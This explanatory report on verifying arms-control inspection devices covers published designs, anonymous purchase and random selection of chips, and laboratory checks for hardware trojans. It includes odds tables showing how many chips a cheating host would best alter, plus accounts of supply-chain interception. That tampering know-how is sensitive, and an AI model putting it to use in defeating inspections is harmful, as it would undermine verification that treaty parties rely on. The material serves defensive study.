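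Eric Schlaepfer used the same map to build the Monster 6502. A reader of his blog post *The MOnSter 6502* (2016) quotes him as saying that he converted the list of connections into a spreadsheet of 3,510 lines and began entering the transistors into a schematic one by one in July 2015. The finished processor fills a 12-by-15-inch board, according to Elektor's *Frankenstein'ed* (2016). Contacts around the edge let people probe the signal on any of the 40 pins.

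Schlaepfer built the replica from the Visual 6502 map, so it is not an independent reading of the silicon. Like the simulated games, it shows that the map describes a working processor. If the original team had overlooked a small circuit that normally stays inactive, neither test would have revealed it. The photographs are better evidence of whether a circuit was missed, because anyone can compare them with the map.

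A reconstruction can also remain closed. When a reader asked Schlaepfer for his schematics in 2017, he said he planned to share them at some point.

### What the parties gain by publishing

Publishing the design lets people outside the inspectorate look for faults. Kütt and colleagues hoped that specialists from many fields would attack IBX, and suggested offering it as a cheap kit. Few outsiders could get permission to test a machine that exists only in a weapons laboratory.

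Publishing the design also reduces dependence on one supplier. If a single company holds the layout files, the parties need that company for every repair, and the inspector cannot order a copy elsewhere for comparison. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) makes this argument for an open security chip, which a customer can buy from a commercial partner or manufacture independently.

States that did not take part in the negotiation can also check a published design, which matters for any treaty that more countries may join later. Limited access to software has already caused trouble in nuclear diplomacy. TRANSCEND Media Service's *Arms-Control Lessons from the Volkswagen Scandal* describes a plan to modify Iran's Arak reactor. Engineers commonly simulate reactors with MCNP, a program from the US weapons laboratories, but American law prohibited its export to Iran. The parties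 could not independently check all the calculations unless they could all use the same programs. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests has tried to avoid such problems by replacing proprietary technology with open-source or in-house alternatives.

### Rehearsed attacks and secrecy laws

A host with the complete design can build a replica to test different triggers and altered parts in private until it finds an attack that inspectors are unlikely to notice. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept that openness could help a host deceive the monitoring equipment, especially if the designers have had too little time to remove its weaknesses.

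Commercial testers also treat publication as a risk. In *Baochip-1x*, a blog post about his new security chip, hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang describes how he understands the Common Criteria, an international certification standard. A flaw counts as more serious if public source code makes it easier to find and exploit, so an open chip can score worse than a closed chip with the same flaw. Open chips can still be certified, since OpenTitan advertises certified designs.

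In most nuclear proposals, the host either builds the machine or examines it before use, so the host can make a replica even if the design is never published. Secrecy mainly keeps the design from people who might have helped the inspector. The case for secrecy is stronger if the inspector supplies the equipment, or if the host hopes to cheat by presenting a carefully prepared object to an unaltered machine.

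Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be best to publish some details and keep others confidential, so that a cheat has to worry about both known and unknown checks. Inspectors could, for example, publish the whole circuit but not reveal in advance which items they will measure. Keeping part of the circuit secret would be risky, because the host would have good reason to refuse a device with unexplained functions.

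Secrecy rules can also prevent publication. Geelhood and colleagues warned that export controls might force the Mayak designers to use less advanced computers or seek an exemption, and advised them to choose computers whose documents they could share. The guidelines recommend storing thresholds and reference data apart from the program, which would let the parties publish the program while keeping those values secret. If the law still forbids publication, the host can disclose the design only to the treaty parties, but they then lose the help of outside reviewers.

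### Whether anyone reads a published design

Publication does not guarantee that anyone competent will study the design. Baker and colleagues note that people have examined the open-source Linux operating system for decades, yet have found more than 1,000 security vulnerabilities in recent years alone. This is partly because Linux has millions of lines of code and keeps changing, whereas an inspection device could run a short, fixed program.

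Some evidence suggests that openness attracts skilled attackers. An interviewee told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that does "90%" of its red-teaming, or simulated attacks, on open-source hardware. Open systems are easier to study, and their developers tend to be more willing to make changes in response. This second-hand account of one laboratory doesn't show how common the practice is or that open hardware ends up more secure. But it suggests that the parties could get more testing for the same money if they published the design.

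OpenTitan is probably the best current example of organised review. It is an open design for a *root of trust*, a small circuit that checks whether a computer is starting with authorised software. Nuvoton began producing the chip in February 2025, and Google announced in March 2026 that Chromebook laptops containing it were on sale. Google also planned to use it in its data centres later that year. Engineers are adapting parts of the design for Caliptra, a root of trust that fits inside larger data-centre chips.

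More than 300 people have contributed to OpenTitan, which regularly runs over 40,000 automated tests overnight. Its code for the circuits and their tests is more than 446,000 lines long. At a line a minute, one person would need about 930 eight-hour days to read it all, but just over four to read the roughly 2,000 instructions of IBX II.

Specialists have also attacked the finished chip. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes a German security laboratory's tests on engineering samples and production chips. The laboratory's methods include measuring electrical leakage and deliberately causing faults. Its work with the design teams led to several improvements. The testers had joined the OpenTitan coalition, so they were not fully independent, but they found things to fix in a design that many people had already read.

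Huang's chip, the Baochip-1x, shows what can happen with less preparation. He launched a campaign to sell its first evaluation boards in March 2026. A reader of his blog then questioned the published code's circuit for AES, a standard encryption method. The circuit splits secret values into two random-looking parts so that its power consumption does not reveal them, but the reader said researchers had known since 2005 that brief signals inside such circuits can still leak the secret. Huang replied that he could well believe the criticism, and that the circuit came from his partner CrossBar and he had neither designed nor reviewed it. CrossBar later published a defense of its design choices.

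Publication helped here because a stranger raised a plausible problem that would have stayed hidden in a closed design. But the factory had already made the first chips. For an inspection device, the parties should therefore publish early, pay several teams to attack the design rather than count on volunteers, and allow time for changes before manufacture.

The Baochip-1x is also only "mostly open". Every part that computes on data can be inspected, but some other parts, including the internal bus and the circuits that drive the pins, are closed. Huang compares these to wires because data should pass through them unchanged, but he admits that nobody can completely rule out a backdoor in them. In an inspection device, a pin circuit could carry the verdict to the green lamp, so a backdoor that sometimes changed the signal there would be enough to falsify the result.

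### The unit on the table

A published design gives the inspector no evidence that a particular machine follows it. Huang reached this conclusion after building Novena, an open-source laptop that journalists described as more trustworthy. In *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn't Solve the Trust Problem*, he wrote that "open hardware is precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", and that he had no inherent reason to trust either.

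Huang's argument starts from a difference between software and hardware. Experts can review a program once and publish its hash. Other people can then hash their own copy just before running it, and a match shows that it is the program the experts reviewed. Huang points out that chips have no equivalent "hardware hash function". Inspecting a modern chip closely enough usually destroys it, so the chip that was checked is not the one that gets used.

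A factory could therefore publish a faultless design and make something else. Huang has changed the masks for chips after their designs were supposedly finished. Geelhood and colleagues worried that a host could order two custom chips that look identical but work differently, and swap them when convenient. Even a genuine copy of an open circuit may not protect the machine, because, as Baker and colleagues warn, an open root of trust inside a larger chip could be a decoy that doesn't control the rest of the chip.

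Huang's statement is too strong for a device simple enough to inspect. He limits his argument to hardware of "sufficient complexity", and he later designed Betrusted, a communication device that owners could partly check themselves. They can hold its keyboard up to a light to see the switches and wires, and examine the transistors in its display with a cheap microscope. An inspector who can see that much detail needs the published design to know which parts belong there.

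Tampering can also happen after the machine or its parts leave the factory. Huang lists couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers among the people who could do it. Someone with no job in the supply chain can also buy a product, alter it and return it in its original box to the seller, who may then send it to the intended victim.

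## Buy commercial parts anonymously and select them at random

Anyone who wants to tamper with a part bound for an inspection has to know which part to tamper with. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million copies of a microcontroller a year, and the parties to a treaty buy 20 from an ordinary shop and pick one at random for the inspection device. If the manufacturer has altered 20 of the million, the chance that the device contains an altered chip is 1 in 50,000. For an even chance, the manufacturer would have to alter half a million chips. Nearly all of those would go to other customers, some of whom take chips apart and could discover the alteration.

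Random selection maintains this uncertainty after the purchase. The inspector randomly picks one copy for the measurement and another to examine at home. Nobody knows in advance which copy will go where, so a host that alters some of them risks sending an altered copy to the inspector's laboratory.

MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warned in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that people often treat random selection as a panacea. It gives the inspector months to examine a copy in a private laboratory instead of hours at a warhead site, but somebody still has to do the examination. The inspector also has to know that nobody has changed either copy since the selection, which is difficult if one of them sits in a host building many miles inside the country.

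### Components and complete instruments

Buying anonymously works best for components such as resistors, logic chips and small microcontrollers, which have published data sheets and thousands of buyers. A complete commercial instrument contains closed firmware and may have so few buyers that the seller can recognise them.

ORTEC's Fission Meter is a portable neutron detector designed to help identify nuclear material in counter-terrorism work. *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* (Kerr, Decman and colleagues, 2018) describes how Lawrence Livermore turned it into an inspection device, starting in 2011. Its 30 helium-filled tubes detect neutrons, and a circuit board counts how many arrive within periods of 1 to 512 microseconds. Livermore's software uses these counts to estimate the mass of plutonium-240, then shows only whether the mass is above a threshold.

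Using a commercial instrument saved a lot of time, and the team had a working system ready for a joint exercise in England that year. In 2013 trials, the estimates were about 30% too high. After the team rescaled its model of the detector's efficiency, the average estimate was 106 grams for a true mass of 105 grams. The team chose the scaling to fit those same measurements, so the close agreement is weak evidence that the device would be accurate on a new object.

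The Fission Meter does much more than an inspection needs. Its original counting board has five modes, but the mass measurement uses only one, and its software also has functions for mobile and static searches. The program calculates the mass using the distance to the object, which the operator enters, so a host could shift the result by entering a false distance, without altering any electronics. The meter measures only plutonium-240, so the parties need another instrument to find the isotopic ratio before they can calculate the total mass of plutonium.

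Kerr and colleagues left authentication for later. They noted that the electronics had not been designed for authentication, and that a heavily modified instrument would no longer be a commercial one. They mainly suggested concentrating on the counting board, which is the hardest part to authenticate but cheap enough to buy in quantity. The parties would draw two boards at random from a small stock, install one and let the inspector take the other home.

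If the inspector examines only one board, a cheating host has a fairly good chance of escaping detection. If the host has altered three boards out of six, the chance that the instrument gets an altered board and the inspector a clean one is 3/6 × 3/5, or 30%. With half of a much larger stock altered, it would still be about 25%. The inspector would also learn nothing about the rest of the instrument. Kerr and colleagues considered adding a simple, custom-made computing block and display, and enclosing them with the Fission Meter in a tamper-evident case. This would reduce the need to check the laptop, but the counting board would still be inside.

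### Who was last alone with the equipment

Under Brotz's rule, equipment counts as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it, so storing parts with one party can cancel the benefit of buying them anonymously. Suppose the host sends someone to buy 20 microcontrollers for cash, then keeps them in its own warehouse for six months. The shop did not know what they were for and could not have prepared them, but the host knows and has had the time and privacy to alter them.

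Random selection still gives some protection here, as long as the parties draw the chip after the six months, because the host then has to guess which chip the device will contain. If they draw the chip first and then leave it with the host, the host needs to alter only that one.

The rule applies equally to the inspector. If the inspector takes the chips back to a hotel overnight, the host has to consider that they may contain a hidden transmitter. Brotz mentions that the host and inspector could each supply some of the components and assemble the equipment together. But each party would still have held some of the components alone, so it is better for both to stay with the parts from the moment of purchase.

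Arms control treaties already have rules for shared storage. Under the 1991 START treaty, inspectors brought their own radiation equipment, which included some ordinary products. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* list three Hewlett-Packard calculators and two Maglite torches in the American kit, and two Casio calculators in the Russian one. Before the first inspection, the inspecting side had to give the host a sample of nearly every item to buy or examine. The inspecting side could then store up to three sets at each point of entry, in tamper-proof containers that it supplied. On arrival, the inspectors checked the containers and chose one set.

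There were three sets and none was destructively examined, so if the host had altered one without leaving a trace, the inspectors would have had a one-in-three chance of choosing it. START could tolerate this risk because the equipment only counted neutrons and the inspectors could see the numbers.

New START kept the shared storage. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the inspectors' own locks and seals secured the containers, and both sides had to be present to open them, but the host was allowed to provide the containers. For a machine that measures warheads, the older arrangement seems safer, because a container provided by the host could have a removable back, which would make the lock and seal on the door useless.

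### How to buy twenty chips

The US State Department's *5 FAH-2 H-830 Procurement* (2007), part of a handbook for embassies, describes a procedure for buying equipment for secure rooms. The buyer identifies several sellers, usually at least three, that have the item in stock, and picks one seller at random. An American with a security clearance then visits without warning, chooses the units at random and takes them away immediately. The seller may not refer the buyer to another shop. A general US government list of security controls, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-05*, includes similar measures, such as hiding what a component is for and making "blind or filtered buys".

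The State Department allows random purchase of electronics only at posts where the technical threat is low or medium. This is sensible because a hostile security service could follow the buyer or tamper with the stock of every suitable shop in the city. One alternative in the handbook is to ask an embassy in another country to buy the item. Two treaty parties could also buy parts in a third country.

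The embassy procedure protects one government, whereas an inspection device has to satisfy two. The parties could adapt it as follows:

1. Each party proposes sellers that stock the exact part. The parties agree on at least three and keep the list secret.
2. A joint team, with buyers from both parties, draws one seller by lot on the day and goes there unannounced.
3. The team takes 20 units from the shelf and pays like any other customer.
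4. Both parties seal the box before leaving the shop. From then on, someone from each side accompanies it, and nobody opens it alone.
5. Just before assembly, the parties draw five units for destructive examination and one for the device. The other 14 go back under both seals as spares.
6. The inspector's laboratory examines the five. The device also stays under both seals, and nobody measures a warhead with it until the results are in.

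Neither side must be able to rig a draw. The parties could number the chips from 0 to 19, and each side could seal a number from that range in an envelope. They would open the envelopes together, add the two numbers and divide by 20, and the remainder would be the number of the chip selected. If either side chose its number at random, every chip would be equally likely. For later draws, they would renumber the remaining chips and divide by the number left.

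The host also has to certify the device. MacArthur and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the parties design the system together and that the host certify every copy before the draw. The host can certify the 20 chips in the same way if the inspector is present, or draw a few spares to examine in its own laboratory. MacArthur and colleagues warned that the whole process could be cumbersome and expensive, and that the draw was only a small part of it.

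The expense depends largely on what the parties choose as a unit. Twenty large neutron detectors would use up a budget that could easily cover twenty cheap chips. MacArthur's group therefore proposed building detectors from randomly selected modules. They showed a neutron detector made of six plastic slabs, each small enough to ship home for examination. They also cautioned against making modules too small, because small items are easier to lose track of. A chip is small enough to swap by sleight of hand, so keeping each one in a numbered, sealed bag would help.

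Geelhood and colleagues preferred to put the program's memory chip in a socket, because inspectors can then pick one of several copies at random and plug it in. A chip soldered to the board is much harder to select this way.

Not every part needs 20 copies. Buying that many of each for a device with 500 components, like the analogue one Kowitt and colleagues built, would mean buying 10,000 parts and destroying 2,500 of them. Most of these would be simple parts such as resistors, which an inspector can test individually. The parties can save the full procedure for chips too complex to check without damaging them.

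### The odds for a cheating host

Suppose someone has altered *k* of the 20 chips before the draw. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to choose five chips for examination, where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. Of these, C(20 − *k*, 5) contain no altered chip. If the laboratory receives only clean chips, all *k* altered ones are among the remaining 15, and the device gets one of them with probability *k*/15. The chance that the cheating succeeds is therefore

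P(*k*) = [C(20 − *k*, 5) / C(20, 5)] × (*k* / 15)

With one altered chip, this is 11,628 / 15,504 × 1/15, or 0.75 × 0.067, which comes to 5%.

| Altered chips | Chance that all five examined chips are clean | Chance that the device then gets an altered chip | Chance that cheating succeeds | Chance that the laboratory finds an altered chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 25% |
| 2 | 55% | 13% | 7.4% | 45% |
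| 3 | 40% | 20% | 8.0% | 60% |
| 4 | 28% | 27% | 7.5% | 72% |
| 5 | 19% | 33% | 6.5% | 81% |
| 6 | 13% | 40% | 5.2% | 87% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 67% | 1.1% | 98% |

A cheating host has the best chance of success, about 8%, if it alters three chips. A cautious host would probably alter only one, because it would then be 5 times as likely to be caught as to succeed, rather than 7.5 times with three. Neither option is attractive to a state that would have to explain an altered chip to its treaty partner. In 70% of cases with one altered chip, the host neither succeeds nor is caught at first, because the chip is among the spares, where a later examination could still find it.

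The device uses one chip out of 20, so a single altered chip has a 5% chance of being used, no matter how many others are destroyed. Destroying ten chips instead of five makes it riskier to alter several, which lowers the cheater's best chance from 8% to 5%. Buying 40 chips and destroying ten lowers it to about 4%.

Repeated sampling also helps the inspector. If the parties bought a new batch for each of ten inspections and the host altered one chip in each, the chance that the laboratory never found an altered chip would be 0.75¹⁰, or under 6%.

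By the same arithmetic, buying the whole batch from one randomly chosen seller, as the State Department does, appears safer. Suppose one of four sellers is working for the host. If the parties buy five chips from each, the dishonest seller can alter three of the 20, which gives an 8% chance of success. If they buy all 20 from one seller, they have only a one-in-four chance of choosing the dishonest one, so the overall chance of success falls to 2%. Chips from one seller are also more likely to come from the same production run, so the laboratory has fewer innocent differences to explain.

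A manufacturer that does not know who the buyers are faces similar odds. If it alters a fraction *f* of the chips it makes, the probability that the device gets an altered chip and the laboratory gets five clean ones is *f*(1 − *f*)⁵. This probability is highest, at 6.7%, when *f* is one sixth. A company that makes a million chips a year would have to alter about 167,000 of them to get even that chance.

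### When the laboratory misses an altered chip

These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. Suppose instead that it recognises each one with probability *d*. If *j* of the five chips are altered, the chance that it misses them all is (1 − *d*)ʲ, and *k* − *j* altered chips remain among the other 15. Adding up the possible values of *j* gives

P(*k*) = Σ [C(*k*, *j*) × C(20 − *k*, 5 − *j*) / C(20, 5)] × (1 − *d*)ʲ × (*k* − *j*) / 15

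When *d* is 1, only the term for *j* = 0 is left, which is the earlier formula.

| Altered chips | *d* = 100% | *d* = 80% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 9.2% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 9.5% | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| 6 | 5.2% | 8.1% | 14.3% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 3.6% | 12.2% | 30.2% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.4% | 6.1% | 33.7% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.03% | 3.1% | 32.8% |

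If a laboratory detects 80% of the altered chips it examines, the cheater's best chance of success stays below 10%. That chance rises to 14% if the laboratory detects 50%, and to about a third if it detects 20%, in which case the cheater does best by altering 16 of the 20 chips. If the laboratory can't recognise the alteration at all, the cheater can alter every chip and be certain of success.

The table is probably too optimistic, because it treats each examination as an independent chance to notice an alteration. The five altered chips would normally all have the same alteration, so a laboratory that misses it in one is likely to miss it in the others. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the laboratory's methods reveal this kind of alteration in every chip and a 20% chance that they never do. A host that altered all 20 chips would then succeed 20% of the time, instead of the 0.03% in the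 table. Using different methods therefore helps more than repeating one method on more chips. The most direct method is to take the chips apart and compare them with the design, but the laboratory can also run tests on them first.

### COVERT: testing a processor without its design

Most methods for finding trojans in chips require either the chip's design or a copy known to be clean. The buyer of a commercial processor usually has neither. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) tried to work without either in *COVERT* by studying a similar processor with a public design. Processors that run the same instructions tend to share many of the rare conditions that could trigger a trojan.

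The researchers simulated an open processor, mor1kx Cappuccino, running ordinary benchmark programs and recorded how often each internal signal changed. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, then described the signals that rarely changed as events that a programmer could cause, such as an attempt to read memory at a misaligned address. It also wrote short test programs to cause these events. If a program did not compile, got stuck or failed to cause the event, the model received the error and tried again.

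Hasan and colleagues then used these programs on two other processors, whose designs they treated as unknown. Marocchino runs the same instructions as the original but organises the work differently. PicoRV32 uses a different but similar instruction set, so the language model had to translate the programs. These are the results for the rarest events, with a rarity score of 5% or less:

| Processor and function | Rare events | Events triggered | Share |
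|---|---|---|---|
| Marocchino, fetching instructions | 78 | 62 | 79% |
| Marocchino, decoding instructions | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Marocchino, arithmetic | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Marocchino, loading and storing data | 107 | 85 | 79% |
| Marocchino, control | 86 | 74 | 86% |
| PicoRV32, whole processor | 101 | 86 | 85% |

Some trojans activate only after several events instead of one. For simulated triggers of this kind on Marocchino, coverage ranged from about 60% in the instruction-fetching part to nearly 100% in the decoding and arithmetic parts.

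These results are good for a method that needs no access to the target's design, but they are not detection rates. The researchers measured how many potential triggers their programs activated in a simulation, where they could watch the internal signals. An inspector with a real chip would also have to notice the active trojan's effect, which might be as slight as one changed digit. So the 85% is not a value for *d* in the table above.

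Hasan and colleagues have published their test programs, so a host could run them and choose a trigger event that they miss. Inspectors could respond by generating their own programs and keeping them secret. Such tests do not damage a chip, so the parties could run them on all 20 chips before the draw, in addition to the destructive examination.

### Flaws in every copy

Buying parts anonymously and selecting them at random does not protect against a flaw that every copy shares. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. The errors occurred because a table inside the chip lacked five entries. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong, and set aside $475 million, largely to replace the chips.

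The Pentium flaw was an accident, but a deliberate one would reach buyers in the same way. If someone had bought 20 early Pentiums, even from different shops, every chip would have had the same fault. Comparing the chips with one another would not have revealed it, and ordinary tests would almost certainly have missed it.

A saboteur who puts a flaw in every copy of a chip has to make it useful against a device that may not exist yet, so a vintage chip's age gives some protection. For newer chips, the parties could use two processors from unrelated manufacturers and require both to reach the same result. A flaw in every copy of one processor would then not be enough to turn the lamp green. But the inspector would have to check two processors, plus the circuit that compares their results.

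### Interception and known customers

Someone can tamper with a genuine product from an honest seller on its way to the customer. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 US National Security Agency document leaked by Edward Snowden. It described how the agency intercepted shipments of servers and routers to its targets, installed implants and sent the packages on. Photographs showed staff opening a Cisco box. The agency did not need the manufacturer's cooperation, because it only had to know which package was going to whom.

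Buying parts off the shelf and carrying them away leaves no delivery for such an agency to intercept. But the finished device still has to travel to the inspection site, and by then everybody knows what it is for, so both parties would have to accompany it.

The danger is greater when the attacker can also act as the seller. Hasan and colleagues cite the pager and walkie-talkie attacks in Lebanon as evidence of the threat from untrusted components. In September 2024, thousands of Hezbollah members' pagers exploded. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in them and sold them to the group through front companies. The attack depended on knowing the customer, since the same pagers on general sale would have reached strangers. It would have been much harder to sell tampered devices to a joint team that chose its own shop at random.

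### Counterfeits, old parts and small markets

An anonymous buyer can end up with fakes. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, bought 16 military-grade electronic parts through internet trading platforms. According to GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), none was legitimate, and some had part numbers that belong to no real product. To join the platforms, GAO's investigators had invented a company with a fictitious owner, employees and website. Two governments could hide their identity in the same way, but they would be buying from the same sellers. GAO's sample was small and covered parts that attract counterfeiters, so the share of fakes among common chips in ordinary shops is probably far lower.

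Counterfeit chips cause trouble for an inspection even though most counterfeiters want money and have no interest in warheads. The laboratory would report a relabelled chip as altered, because it does not match the design of the chip named on its label. The host could also alter a chip and blame a counterfeiter. The parties can reduce the risk of counterfeits by buying from the manufacturer's authorised distributors, provided that these sell from stock and do not insist on knowing the final user.

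Treaties can also outlast commercial products. Sandia designed the first neutron detectors for missile inspections in the late 1980s, and inspectors were still using them decades later. By the end, the team was calling retired suppliers to ask for spare parts, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*. A buyer who has to call suppliers this way is no longer anonymous. Sandia then built fewer than 24 sets of new equipment from commercial and custom parts, and the maker of a custom part knows who ordered it.

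The parties could avoid the search for spares by buying enough at the start to last the whole treaty. They would then have to guard the stock for decades, and one undetected break-in could compromise all of it. It would be sensible to examine a few units from the stock every few years as well as at the start.

Anonymity gives little protection when a part has only a handful of makers or buyers. Someone who orders several Fission Meters is probably a government agency, and ORTEC could easily guess which kind. Makers of advanced AI chips also know their largest customers. In such markets, the parties have to assume that the seller knows who they are. They can still select units at random, because they choose after delivery and the seller cannot know in advance which units they will pick.

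## Check samples of the finished device against the design

An honestly purchased chip can still differ from its design, and the factory that assembles the board can add a connection. To find such differences, the inspector's laboratory can compare samples of the device with the published documents. It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks and leave those that need rare equipment or destroy the sample until last:

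| Check | What the laboratory compares the sample with | What it can miss | Destroys the part? | How a simple design helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the board | Layout files or a trusted board | Anything inside a chip, under a chip or in a buried copper layer | No | Two-layer boards have no buried tracks |
| Electrical tests | Netlist, data sheets or a trusted copy | A function that stays inactive during the test | No | There are fewer connections to measure |
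| X-rays | Drawings or pictures of a trusted copy | Circuits too small for the X-rays to resolve | Usually not | Separate, coarse parts are easier to see |
| Electromagnetic measurement | A trusted chip, or a statistical model of the same chip | A trojan that is inactive or very small | No | Less other activity hides the trojan |
| Removing a chip's layers | Layout files or pictures of another copy | Changes that do not show in the pictures | Yes | There are fewer and larger features to compare |

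### Photographs and electrical tests

An inspector can photograph both sides of a board, overlay the pictures on the layout files and look for any track or component that appears in only the pictures or only the files. This works best on a bare board, because chips hide whatever runs underneath them. The photographs don't show what the chips contain.

An inspector can check the same board with a meter. Every pair of points that the netlist connects should conduct, and no other pair should. A board with 40 separate connections has 780 pairs to test for unwanted contact, and a board with 400 has 79,800. At ten seconds per pair, testing by hand would take about two hours for the smaller board and nine days without a break for the larger one. A machine would be much faster, but the inspector would have to trust it.

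Once the chips are in place, current can flow through them, which makes the readings harder to interpret. The laboratory can instead compare the finished board with a trusted copy, for example by measuring how much current each draws while running the same program. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends routine functional and electrical tests, including power measurements, for high-security chips because these tests are cheap and leave the chip intact, even though a chip with a hidden switch can pass them.

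Idaho National Laboratory investigated a related check for new detector electronics for the International Atomic Energy Agency. All circuits produce some random electrical noise, and a device attached between the detector and its electronics can change that noise. The check needs no test signal because the inspector only measures the noise.

### X-rays

Plastic and silicon are fairly transparent to X-rays, while copper, solder and gold wires stand out. An X-ray picture can therefore show a buried track, a second chip in the same package or an extra wire to a pin.

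The transistors of a modern chip are too small for ordinary X-ray equipment. Dorschel and colleagues report that imaging them with X-rays has so far required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, and that infrared imaging lacks the resolution to show them. Huang has developed a way to view the silicon inside a packaged chip, but according to *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*, it cannot distinguish individual *cells*, the small ready-made circuits that designers combine into a chip.

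X-rays are most useful for devices like Kowitt and colleagues' analogue circuit, whose separate parts have much larger features than a processor's. They are less reliable for a vintage processor such as the 6502, because the laboratory would have to remove the layers of a well-made fake to detect the forgery.

### Electromagnetic measurements

A circuit emits a weak electromagnetic field whenever it switches, and a small probe above the chip can record it. An active trojan changes the field's pattern. Most methods look for this change by comparing the chip with one known to be clean. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) tried to detect it without a clean chip in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*.

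Researchers configured an FPGA to encrypt data and made four altered versions. Two leaked the encryption key after certain inputs, and two stopped encrypting and passed the input straight through. A probe 1.25 mm across recorded the field during 1,000 encryptions. Software turned each recording into a picture of the energy at each moment and frequency, extracted features from it with a neural network and reduced them to one number. It then checked whether the 1,000 numbers formed one group or two. The unaltered version produced one group, while each altered version produced two, with 21% to 50% of the recordings in the smaller group.

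The researchers knew the triggers and supplied them, which an inspector could not do. Their method flags a chip as suspicious only if the smaller group contains at least 20% of the recordings, yet they expect a triggered trojan to appear in as few as 2–5%. One of their trojans was active in only about 11% of the encryptions, and it reached the 20% threshold only because the software put about twice that many recordings in the smaller group.

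Treaty parties can obtain a reference that an ordinary buyer lacks. They could record the emissions of all 20 chips in a batch while each runs the same program, then draw five to destroy. If the laboratory finds those five clean, their recordings become the reference for the chip in the device.

This comparison is easier with a simple processor. A hundred extra transistors would add 2.4% to the 4,237 in a 6502, but only 0.0025% to a processor with 4 million. The 6502 is also slow enough for the equipment in this experiment to take 500 readings per clock tick. The inspector would have to make the recordings before the secret measurement, because the host is unlikely to allow a probe that could pick up the warhead's data.

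### Removing a chip's layers

To see a modern chip's circuits in detail, the laboratory usually has to take the chip apart. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reconstructing circuits. The work generally goes as follows:

1. Remove the package, usually by dissolving the plastic in acid.
2. Cut through one sample to find the thickness and material of each layer.
3. Strip another sample layer by layer, by polishing, etching or ion beam, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope.
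4. Join the pictures of each layer and align the layers with one another.
5. Identify the transistors and wires, then work out which gates connect to which.

A slip during polishing can destroy a layer, and dust can hide details, so a perfect result takes several samples. The equipment can cost millions of dollars.

If the laboratory has the chip's layout files, it can compare the pictures with them directly and skip most of the reconstruction. Makers of commercial chips rarely release these files, so the laboratory may have to compare the chip with another copy or reconstruct the circuit, as enthusiasts did for the 6502.

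For an FPGA, the pictures show only the blank chip, and the inspector still has to check the configuration file. Several papers claim to have completely decoded a manufacturer's file format, but Karadağ and colleagues found that the tests behind these claims were minimal, with one using only a 3-bit adder. The only usable public tools for recovering a circuit from such a file are incomplete open-source projects such as Project X-Ray and IceStorm.

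### The 2023 test on four chips

Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested how well a laboratory can find small changes in chips by comparing pictures of them with layout files in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2023). Team member Thorben Moos had designed four chips, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and had the finished chips from the factory.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Moos altered the chips' layout files because nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip. Each chip then differed from its file in ten places. The chip appeared to have an extra cell in four of them and the wrong cell in the other six. His colleagues searched for the differences without knowing where they were. They removed the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the layer that contains the cells, and photographed only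 that layer. Software then compared each cell with the layout.

Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

| Feature size | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Time to take the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
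| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

In total, the team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. The chip with the smallest features was the hardest to check, but feature size was not the only factor, since the 90 nm chip produced many more false alarms than the 65 nm chip. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair could hide a whole row of cells.

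The overall score combines very different results for different chips. The software missed nothing in 30 attempts on the three larger sizes, though the true miss rate there could still be as high as 10% at 95% confidence. At 28 nanometres, it found only three of the six replaced cells, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The team also chose the changes at random, whereas an attacker would look for ones that are hard to notice. However, a hidden switch would often require changing several cells, and the laboratory has to notice only one of them.

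All four chips produced false alarms, so even an unmodified chip would probably fail the software's comparison until someone had checked each alarm. At five minutes each, the 360 alarms on the 28 nm chip would take 30 hours to check.

### Why better pictures are not enough

The team hoped that better pictures would prevent the misses at 28 nanometres. Team member Steffen Becker told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars. In 2026 Becker, Dorschel and others reanalysed the same pictures and found that image quality was only part of the problem.

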